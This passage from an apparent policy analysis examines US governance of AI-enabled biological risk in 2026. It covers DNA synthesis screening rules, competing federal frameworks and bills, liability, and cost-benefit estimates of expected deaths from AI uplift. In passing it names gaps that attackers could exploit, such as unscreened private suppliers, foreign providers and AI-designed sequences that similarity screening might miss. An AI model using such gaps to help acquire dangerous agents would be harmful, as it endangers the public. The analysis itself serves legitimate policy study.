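In a study published in *Science* in August 2026, for example, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a model trained on genomes to generate hundreds of new viruses that infect bacteria. When they made and tested the designs, 16 worked. In a commentary quoted in Common Dreams' *Scientists Sound Alarm on AI-Generated Biological Viruses Amid Unregulated Industry*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not". The study's viruses pose no danger to people, so the project would probably pass the policy's second condition. A similar project on a more worrying family of viruses would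 get no federal review until someone proposed to make the designs.

Drawing the line there is defensible because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, most designs fail, and reviewing every computational project would burden much harmless science. But a scientist can publish a design, or the model that produced it, and someone outside the federal system can then build the design. The policy leaves this problem to a new group of agencies convened by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It assigns the group to monitor developments in AI and biology but gives it no power to restrict a model.

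### The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA

Turning a computer design into an organism usually requires obtaining DNA. Most scientists order it from specialized companies, and some print it in their own laboratories with benchtop synthesizers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how and an actual capability. A check at this point can also catch designs from any model, including open-weight and foreign models that no US agency will ever review.

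The United States had a framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening from April 2024. The May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* puts the delay at 15 months.

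Under the new policy, a university scientist with a federal grant who wants to order a gene must use a certified supplier. The supplier must verify her identity and screen her order with software that NIST has tested. These rules apply to every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. If the software flags the sequence, it reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. The supplier must keep its records for at least eight years. If the scientist prints the gene herself on a newly bought machine, the machine must not run the job until approved software has authorized it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

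Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, but NIST will now test the software and the suppliers by trying to defeat them. A grant recipient who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years and face a case under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed reactions that several experts gave *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy and thought it would make misuse harder, but found some key wording vague and the minimum-length rule too weak. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA,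 and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older machines.

AI could also make screening less reliable. Screening software has mostly looked for sequences that resemble those of known dangerous organisms. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from NIST that current tools might miss new sequences designed by AI. The alternative is to look for sequences with dangerous functions. A federal standard was due to move toward this approach on October 13, but on October 2 Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance for suppliers had not appeared. NIST now has to maintain the list of concerning sequences and the algorithm for identifying them.

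The policy's biggest gap, which the July policy shares, is that private buyers do not have to use a certified supplier. Suppliers that serve both private buyers and buyers bound by the policy may find it easier to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Foreign suppliers matter too, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier in the US market.

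### What the rules cover between a model and an organism

| Step | Federal rule | Who has to follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a frontier model | June 2026 order | Nobody; developers can volunteer, and cyber capabilities decide which models qualify |
| Developing a biological AI tool, or designing an agent on a computer | July 2026 policy | Federally funded projects that involve an entity of concern |
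| Ordering or printing DNA | November 2026 policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the suppliers that want their business |
| Making or modifying a dangerous agent | July 2026 policy; Select Agent Program | Federally funded researchers; anyone who works with a listed pathogen or toxin |

The binding rules mostly take effect when physical work begins, and they mostly cover scientists with federal grants. These scientists already work in institutions with safety committees and colleagues who might notice something wrong. Most of the rules in the table would not cover the beginner in the uplift studies, who works alone with a chatbot and has no grant, unless the DNA supplier happened to screen all its customers.

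Physical checks can still change how much risk a model adds. In the invented example at the beginning, a model that made an attacker's planning certain to succeed raised the overall chance of success from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. If DNA screening stopped half of the otherwise successful attempts, the chance would fall back to 1 in 2,000. A regulator weighing a model's release should therefore ask how good the later checks are, and could accept a more capable model if they were strong. But screening would not help against an attacker who used a model's advice on a natural pathogen and never ordered DNA.

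### The September accord and later steps

The White House accord of September 2026 covers the models themselves, and its milestones call for each of the six companies to have an external auditor. An auditor could catch failures such as the one that left Anthropic's biological filters off for months. Auditors would find it much harder to decide whether a safeguard is strong enough, or whether it blocks too much legitimate research, because the milestones include no biological standard to compare it with.

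Later federal work on AI risk has continued to focus on cybersecurity. In late November, Newsroom America listed recommendations from a White House AI task force on liability for cyberattacks. For biology, the closest thing to a federal role in a particular model's release may be the program Anthropic is setting up with the government to give life scientists access to Mythos. That program covers only Anthropic and concerns who can use a model after the company has decided to offer it.

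## 2026: competing designs for a federal framework

Under the June 2026 executive order, developers decide whether to let the government review a model before release. Several proposals, including the four below, would give federal officials more authority. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which sets out duties for the largest developers and options for enforcing them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Jassi Pannu (2025) asked a House subcommittee to let CAISI define a narrow set of risky biological AI tools. SecureBio would use federal purchasing and protection from lawsuits to get developers to accept independent testing.

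| Design | Trigger | Evaluator | Decision-maker | Remedy | Benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A large developer commits one of four violations | The developer and an independent evaluator | A federal agency, or a court at the agency's request | Fines; a ban on further releases; in extreme cases, limits on released models | No weighing step; separate investment in biodefense |
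| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use or release of a model at or near the frontier | An agency or licensed private testers, plus evaluators inside the company | A federal authority | Blocking training, internal use or release | No weighing step |
| Pannu, December 2025 | A biological AI tool has a listed capability | CAISI develops the tests | CAISI sets the list | Safety standards tied to test results | CAISI tracks benefits as well as risks |
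| SecureBio, 2026 | The government buys or uses a model, or a developer wants legal protection | Independent organizations | Left open | Loss of federal sales or legal protection; advanced capabilities for verified users only | Tests of whether a model still answers harmless requests |

### Anthropic's June framework

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mainly required companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that disclosure was meant to produce evidence for more precise rules later, and that the risks had since become clear enough to justify binding rules.

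The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, and publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start using an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it.

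A federal agency would then check for four violations:

- the developer did not complete or publish the required documents;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

Only the last of these is about danger. It is a threshold for residual risk, and Anthropic doesn't say how much risk is significant.

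Anthropic also lists ways to stop the agency from overreaching, which legislators could combine. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If government scientists concluded from their own tests that a model was dangerous, but the developer and its evaluator both disagreed and had followed the procedures, the agency could not act. The hardest cases would then depend on the choice of evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones when the stakes are high.

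Under another option, the agency would have to sue. It could impose a temporary remedy in an emergency, but the remedy would lapse if a court did not uphold it. If this rule had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence about Claude Fable 5.

A third option would bar any developer from gaining or losing on grounds unrelated to its model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. Read literally, this would forbid an agency from treating a model more leniently because vaccine researchers depended on it, a consequence Anthropic may not have intended.

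The framework doesn't expressly require the evaluator to finish before a model is released, so a new model could be public for months before an outsider published an opinion on it. It is still stronger than OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment.

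### Anthropic's October draft and Amodei's November principles

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill based on the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from the summer.

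The word "imminent" would make this power hard to use in biology. If a model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year, twice the bill's figure. But nobody could tell a judge that an attack was about to happen. Cyberattacks fit the wording better, because an attacker can use a software flaw within hours of finding it.

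Amodei's November principles point the other way. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release.
2. A government agency or licensed private testers test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, officials can block its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
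3. Independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. Officials can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability level without the safeguards that level requires.

The fifth principle resembles the companies' own frameworks, but with government enforcement. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objected that officials can't enforce a limit until the necessary capability measures exist, and said Amodei concedes they are still in development. This is a serious problem for biology, where written tests and laboratory trials produce such different results. It is less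 of a problem for the other principles, since an evaluator can check whether a company's filters are running without knowing exactly how dangerous the model is.

The waiting period would affect biologists only indirectly. They could use a new model during it, but the next model might reach them later.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. Neither measure is legally required, so Anthropic can abandon either at any time.

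### A short list of biological tools

A rule for large developers would miss most biological AI tools. The larger version of Evo 2 used about a fifth of the compute in Anthropic's threshold, and a nonprofit led its development. Under Pannu's proposal, which is aimed at such tools, CAISI would list the capabilities of concern and review the list at least every six months. Most tools would fall outside the list, so their developers could keep sharing them openly. Pannu argues that clear standards would also help scientists pursue ambitious work without fear of causing harm by accident.

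Congress would also fund CAISI to develop tests for these tools, for use before development and before release. The results would determine which safety standards applied. For instance, the standards might require the developer of a general model for designing working viruses to keep the model's code and weights private.

A list alone would impose no obligations, so Congress would have to decide who enforces the standards and whether they apply to universities as well as companies. A public list also shows people what to look for. CAISI would need tests, most of which don't exist yet. It could start with the developer's claims about a tool and the tool's training data, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed in 2024.

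Pannu says more about benefits than most advocates of regulation do. Under her proposal, CAISI would track both the benefits and the risks of general-purpose models, AI agents and laboratory robots in biology. She also warns that companies may neglect uses such as outbreak detection and better respirator filters because they earn too little, and suggests that the government invest in them. Anthropic likewise recommends public spending on vaccines, antivirals and disease surveillance. In both proposals, the government would pursue the benefits through separate investments, so officials would not have to weigh them against a particular model's risks.

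### Testing as a condition of federal sales

SecureBio wants to avoid another episode like the one in June, when the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals. It proposes requiring an independent biological evaluation of any model the government buys or deploys. Developers that submit their models to testing and fix the problems it finds would also get some protection from lawsuits. A national access standard would keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

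The government could probably set purchasing conditions faster than Congress could create a regulator. But a company that doesn't need federal customers could ignore them, as could a group that gives its model away. Rules tied to research grants have the same weakness.

A 2026 Virginia law directed a state commission to study a similar system, in which developers voluntarily submit their products to expert bodies and earn a seal of approval if they pass. A seal might reassure hospitals and universities, but the developers with the weakest safeguards would have the least reason to apply.

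SecureBio admits that its plan leaves open who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next. Those are the most contested parts of any framework. It argues that officials will need reliable tests whatever they decide, so the country should build them now.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has not come close to adopting any of these designs. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic control could change this, though the White House might be unreceptive. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

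The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it after a broader draft met a hostile reception in June. That 269-page draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that it did too little about advanced AI.

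| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Let the government halt dangerous deployments | House bill; Trahan is reworking it |
| American AI Security Act | Have the National Security Agency evaluate models before release | House bill, introduced November 10 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system | House bill from July |
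| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft | Address catastrophic risks from AI | Senate draft |
| Cantwell framework | Have NIST write standards for catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological threats; require independent audits before release | Outline published October 7 |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Ban "superintelligent" AI | Proposed |

The Senate draft comes from the majority leader, John Thune, with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes as part of a push for stronger federal oversight. Maria Cantwell's outline may matter more than its early stage suggests, because she is the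 top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could become its chair in January.

Much of the argument in Congress is about whether federal law should override state law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported a December 1 debate about a proposed three-year override. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed it because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, wanted one national standard because conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought a federal law should match the strongest state protections.

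The competing designs may disagree less about biology than about AI in general. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and the leading state laws don't set a biological threshold that a federal one would displace. But a federal law that overrode state laws could remove the states' power to make companies publish their frameworks and follow them. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. By November Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

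### The case against binding review

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, has been one of the bluntest critics. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, for an industry-run body like the one that oversees US stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a piece sympathetic to Sacks, quotes him criticizing the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests, that reviews would take years, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and that China would win.

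Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Drug companies, for example, thrive with products that take years to approve, but AI companies replace their models within months. A better reply is that not every proposal would make developers wait for approval. Anthropic's June framework would let them release a model without it, while the American AI Security Act would require a review but limit it to 60 days.

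The thousand researchers in the earlier invented example would lose about 34,000 hours to a 60-day delay, compared with about 59,000 to a year of imperfect tiered access. A short review could therefore take less of researchers' time than a permanent restriction, if it allowed officials to leave the model unrestricted afterward. If officials also restricted access, researchers would lose time to both.

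The argument about China is stronger against some designs than others. A review just before release doesn't have to slow development, because the company can keep working on its next model while it waits. Amodei's waiting period and a power to block training would both slow development on purpose. Amodei accepts part of the objection and opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI blogger thezvi, his answer is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The size of that lead and how much of it a 60- to 90-day wait would use up are empirical questions, and the lead in biology may differ from the lead in general ability.

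Sacks also says that large companies want regulation to keep competitors out. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened startups. Desai similarly charges that US companies facing cheaper Chinese models want barriers that they will define themselves. Anthropic's size limits partly answer this charge, since they would exempt a startup until it was earning or spending hundreds of millions of dollars. But a company can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules weak. Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted, and that bill set a very high bar for blocking a model. The draft also let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who hoped to be hired again might still go easy on a client, so Anthropic's earlier ideas of random assignment and pooled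 funding are worth keeping.

Officials could overreach with or without a new law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out that the administration used informal negotiations to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic and its reported pressure on OpenAI to limit a release. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. A statute with deadlines, published criteria and appeals could restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, as long as it also prevented them from using export controls to bypass it.

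Sacks said in May 2025 that concerns about AI were legitimate but that companies had exaggerated them beyond the evidence, citing Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons as one example. The 2025 laboratory trial gives him some support because it found no clear benefit for beginners, but its result was too uncertain to settle the matter. Weak evidence is a good reason to avoid permanent restrictions but not to reject mandatory testing, which would produce better evidence. Anthropic suggests that policymakers could begin with lighter enforcement and revisit it as models and evaluators improve.

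Other critics think these proposals are too weak. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report well enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming it, and says companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar argues that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Which models the ban covered would depend on how the bill defined such AI, and a model could help someone develop a weapon long before it met most definitions of superintelligence.

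### Whether compliance should protect a company from lawsuits

SecureBio wants a safe harbor (legal protection) for developers that test early and act on the results. Anthropic says following federal rules should not by itself give a company immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption that it did nothing wrong under state law. Amodei repeated in November that a company should pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it obeyed every regulation.

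In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model, finds that it helps with one stage of making a weapon, fixes most of the problem and releases it. A year later an attacker uses the remaining help, and 200 people die. A broad safe harbor might leave the families with no claim. Without one, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have done more, and the company's own test report would be evidence that it knew about the danger. A competitor that had never run the test would have no such report. Relying on lawsuits can therefore make it legally safer for developers not to test.

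The case for rewarding developers with legal protection depends on whether testing is voluntary. SecureBio's plan needs a reward because, apart from federal sales, it doesn't require developers to submit their models. Anthropic's framework makes testing mandatory and penalizes companies that skip it, so it has less need for that incentive. Under a mandate, immunity would reward companies for doing what the law already required and remove a reason to go beyond the test.

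Lawsuits have their own limits in biology. An attacker might use several models, a textbook and some laboratory training, and victims' families would have to show what one model contributed. The damage from a pandemic could also exceed the value of any company. The developer would then pay only a fraction of it, and so has too little incentive to prevent it. Amodei argues more generally that liability is not enough without regulation.

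A narrow protection would fit both positions better than a broad one. Congress could stop plaintiffs from using a test report as proof of negligence if the developer had promptly given it to the government and acted on it, but still let them sue over inadequate safeguards. Anthropic already supports a related protection, a safe harbor for companies that share information about threats.

Congress has been moving toward more liability. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal liability would make developers much more cautious about biology, and probably more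 willing to refuse legitimate scientists.

### One model under three designs

A hypothetical general-purpose model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its developer earns $3 billion a year from AI. The model outscores expert virologists on written tests. In a laboratory trial with 200 beginners in each group, 12 people with the model completed the work, compared with 8 without it. The model therefore appears to multiply the chance of success by 1.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.6. Vaccine researchers who tried the model say it saves them half a day a week. The company wants to release the model with ordinary filters and hopes to sell it to federal agencies.

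Under Anthropic's June framework, the company would publish its test results and release the model. The independent evaluator would then decide whether the remaining risk was significant. A competent evaluator could say yes by giving more weight to the written scores, or no by giving more weight to the trial. If the evaluator said no and Congress had adopted the limit on the agency's discretion, officials could not intervene even if they disagreed. Under the October draft, the model would almost certainly stay on the market, because such an uncertain trial can't prove an imminent danger.

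Pannu's list applies to specialized biological tools, so it would not cover the model. CAISI would test the model and track its benefits and risks, but the company would decide under its own policy whether to release it. If the model could operate a listed virus-design tool, the standards would apply to the tool.

SecureBio's plan would require an independent evaluation before the company could sell to the government. The written scores would probably be enough to show an advanced capability, so the general public would get a restricted version and verified biologists would get a fuller one. The trial's unclear result would matter less under this plan, which would restrict access without proof that beginners can finish the work.

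| Situation | Anthropic's June framework | Pannu's list | SecureBio's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release while laboratory uplift is unclear | Goes ahead for everyone | Goes ahead for everyone | Full version for verified users only |
| A later trial shows clear uplift | The agency can act if the evaluator or the company finds significant remaining risk | CAISI can warn, but the list doesn't apply | Depends on whom Congress empowers to act |
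| The company publishes the weights | Limits on use come too late | The list doesn't apply | Conflicts with access for verified users only |
| A university releases a small virus-design tool instead | Too small to be covered | Covered, if its capability is on the list | Covered only if the government uses it or the access standard includes it |

The last row suggests combining designs, since Pannu's list covers the tools that a rule for large companies misses. Model weights are a harder problem because an agency would have to review them before publication. Amodei's November principles would allow that review, but Anthropic's June framework doesn't clearly require it.

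None of the entries in the table would change if the same model saved vaccine researchers two days a week instead of half a day. Verified users would gain more under SecureBio's plan, but none of the three designs would require an official to consider whether the extra value justified a wider release. To require that, Congress would have to let benefits influence how much risk the rules allow.

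## Turning test results into an acceptable level of risk

To weigh benefits when setting how much risk the rules allow, officials need to express both in comparable terms. A test score measures neither risk nor benefit. A model that scores 60% on a virology test might add a large risk or almost none, depending on who would misuse it and what else they would need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds this gap in one company's policy, which uses capability thresholds as limits on risk but gives no probabilities.

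Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, treats an attack as a chain of six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Because chatbots make public information easier to find, Walsh thinks it reasonable to assume that they improve an attacker's chances at the planning step. But a risk manager can't judge whether that improvement is acceptable without knowing its size. Planning was among the easiest steps in Walsh's rough ranking, so help with the harder laboratory steps would matter more.

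Modest help at several steps can add up. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain. If an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of six steps, the overall chance is 1.6%. Raising three of the steps to 75% increases the overall chance to 5.3%, even though no step has become certain.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

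Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, supplies the missing step for one kind of attack, in which a lone person or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The calculation multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = people with a given background × share able to make the virus × share who get past other obstacles, such as the police × share who try in a given year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic × deaths in that epidemic

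Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else with enough money. In the AI scenario, a hypothetical model passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The estimates leave out any new safeguards.

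| Quantity | Without this AI | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology doctorates able to make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Other science graduates able to make it | 1% | 11% |
| Other science graduates who try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
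| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

(The rows don't multiply exactly, because Righetti ran the model many times with different values and reports the median results.)

The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Under Righetti's central values, people with biology doctorates account for roughly 70% of the original risk, and AI only doubles their ability. The trial result therefore can't substitute for an estimate of the change in risk, even when the trial measures the right skill.

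AI could also affect how many people try to make the virus. If more graduates could make it but no more of them wanted to, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If both ability and willingness rose sharply, expected deaths could exceed 100,000 a year. Willingness is among the quantities with the weakest evidence, and no laboratory trial or benchmark measures it.

Some analysts prefer words to numbers for such judgments. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separately rates changes in the number of attempts, the success rate and the severity of catastrophic terrorism, using terms such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility", and states its confidence in each pathway. This avoids false precision and shows which part of the causal chain is uncertain. But a rule that weighs risks against benefits needs at least rough numbers, because terms like "realistic possibility"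 can't be used to calculate whether a reduction in risk outweighs the harm of delaying a vaccine.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

The rule for using these numbers is simple to state: restrict a model when the expected harm avoided exceeds the benefit lost. The harm avoided is

(yearly risk without the restriction − yearly risk with it) × deaths × value per life

The value per life is a standard figure in government cost-benefit analysis. Righetti uses the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's figure of $8.75 million.

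In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

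The study also gives a figure of 0.4% with safeguards, but subtracting it from 1.5% would be a mistake because it belongs to a different scenario. In that scenario, AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, which raises the risk to 1.25%. Safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, then reduce it to 0.4%. The correct calculation is

(1.25% − 0.4%) × 100,000 deaths = 850 expected deaths avoided per year

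At $8.75 million per life, the measures are worth about $7.4 billion a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Deaths avoided per year | Value per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original calculation | 850 | $7.4 billion |
| Each life valued at $13 million | 850 | $11 billion |
| Safeguards half as effective | 425 | $3.7 billion |
| Risk without safeguards is 0.7%, not 1.25% | 300 | $2.6 billion |
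| Epidemic kills 2.5 million people, not 100,000 | 21,250 | $186 billion |

The death toll affects the estimate most, and 100,000 is the minimum in the study's definition, not an average. The true value could therefore be much higher than $7.4 billion if the forecasts are right. But that value can't be attributed entirely to AI safeguards, because the forecast combines them with DNA screening.

By the same calculation, the restrictions would cause more deaths than they prevented if they delayed medical advances that would have saved more than 850 lives a year. This is true whatever value is assigned to each life.

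The rule can also help with the hypothetical model from the comparison of the three designs, which multiplied beginners' success in the laboratory by about 1.5. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters how different results from a future laboratory trial would change their estimates. For a result in which 5% of people succeeded without AI and 25% with it, the median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. On a straight line between those points, a 1.5-fold increase in success, from 5% to 7.5%, adds 0.05 percentage points. That is 50 expected deaths a year, or about $440 million at $8.75 million per life.

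Suppose that withholding the model would prevent all of this harm, and that a researcher's time is worth $100 an hour. If each researcher lost half a day a week without the model, the loss would be $20,800 per researcher a year, and withholding it would cost more than it saved if it affected more than about 21,000 researchers. If the model saved them two days a week, the break-even number would fall to about 5,300. Under this rule, unlike the three designs, a larger benefit can change the decision. Tiered access would do better than either extreme if it prevented the same harm while losing only 28% of the benefit, as in the earlier invented program. The break-even number would then be about 75,000 researchers.

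This is still only a rough calculation. It includes the value of researchers' time but not the value of the treatments they might discover. Because the trial's result is uncertain, the expected deaths also range from zero a year at the lower end of the trial's interval to 260 at the upper end.

### One release among many

The forecasting study covered language models in general. A regulator deciding on one release needs to know how much that model adds to the risk, which depends on what else is available. If five models are equally capable, restricting only one achieves very little, while restricting all five might avoid the full 850 deaths. If a model is the only one of its kind but a rival will match it in three months, restricting it alone provides about a quarter of the yearly benefit.

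This creates a problem for rules based on marginal risk. Suppose regulators allow any release that adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk, compared with the best model already available. Twenty-four releases that each used the full allowance would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% without breaking the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this approach with that of mature safety-critical industries, which mostly judge risk against a stable baseline.

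A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, would show the total increase in risk. But it would be a poor guide to individual releases, because a later model might be blamed for risks that its rivals had already created. It makes more sense to use both total and marginal risk. Officials could set a ceiling on the total risk added since a fixed date and use marginal risk to decide which restrictions would do the most good. If the total approached the ceiling, they would have to tighten safeguards on all the leading models or strengthen defenses at later stages, such as DNA screening, which no single company can do.

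### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Biological terrorist attacks killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, according to a review that Righetti cites, but that record is little help in estimating the risk of a rare attack that could kill 100,000. Waiting for more evidence wouldn't help much either, because ten years would probably pass without such an epidemic whether the yearly risk is 0.3% (a 97% chance) or 1.5% (an 86% chance). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which considers even worse events, therefore combines an expert survey, earlier risk assessments and simple models, and describes the results as rough orders of magnitude.

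Experts are the main alternative source, but they disagree widely. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, those figures correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to review the lone-attacker model. The group's medians were close to Righetti's, but some individuals gave ranges that did not overlap.

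The way officials combine such estimates can decide the result. If three experts say 0.01%, 0.3% and 3%, the median is 0.3% but the average is 1.1%. A median keeps one extreme opinion from dominating, but expected harm should include the high estimate if it has a real chance of being right. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is also a median, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, as this range suggests, its average is about four times the median.

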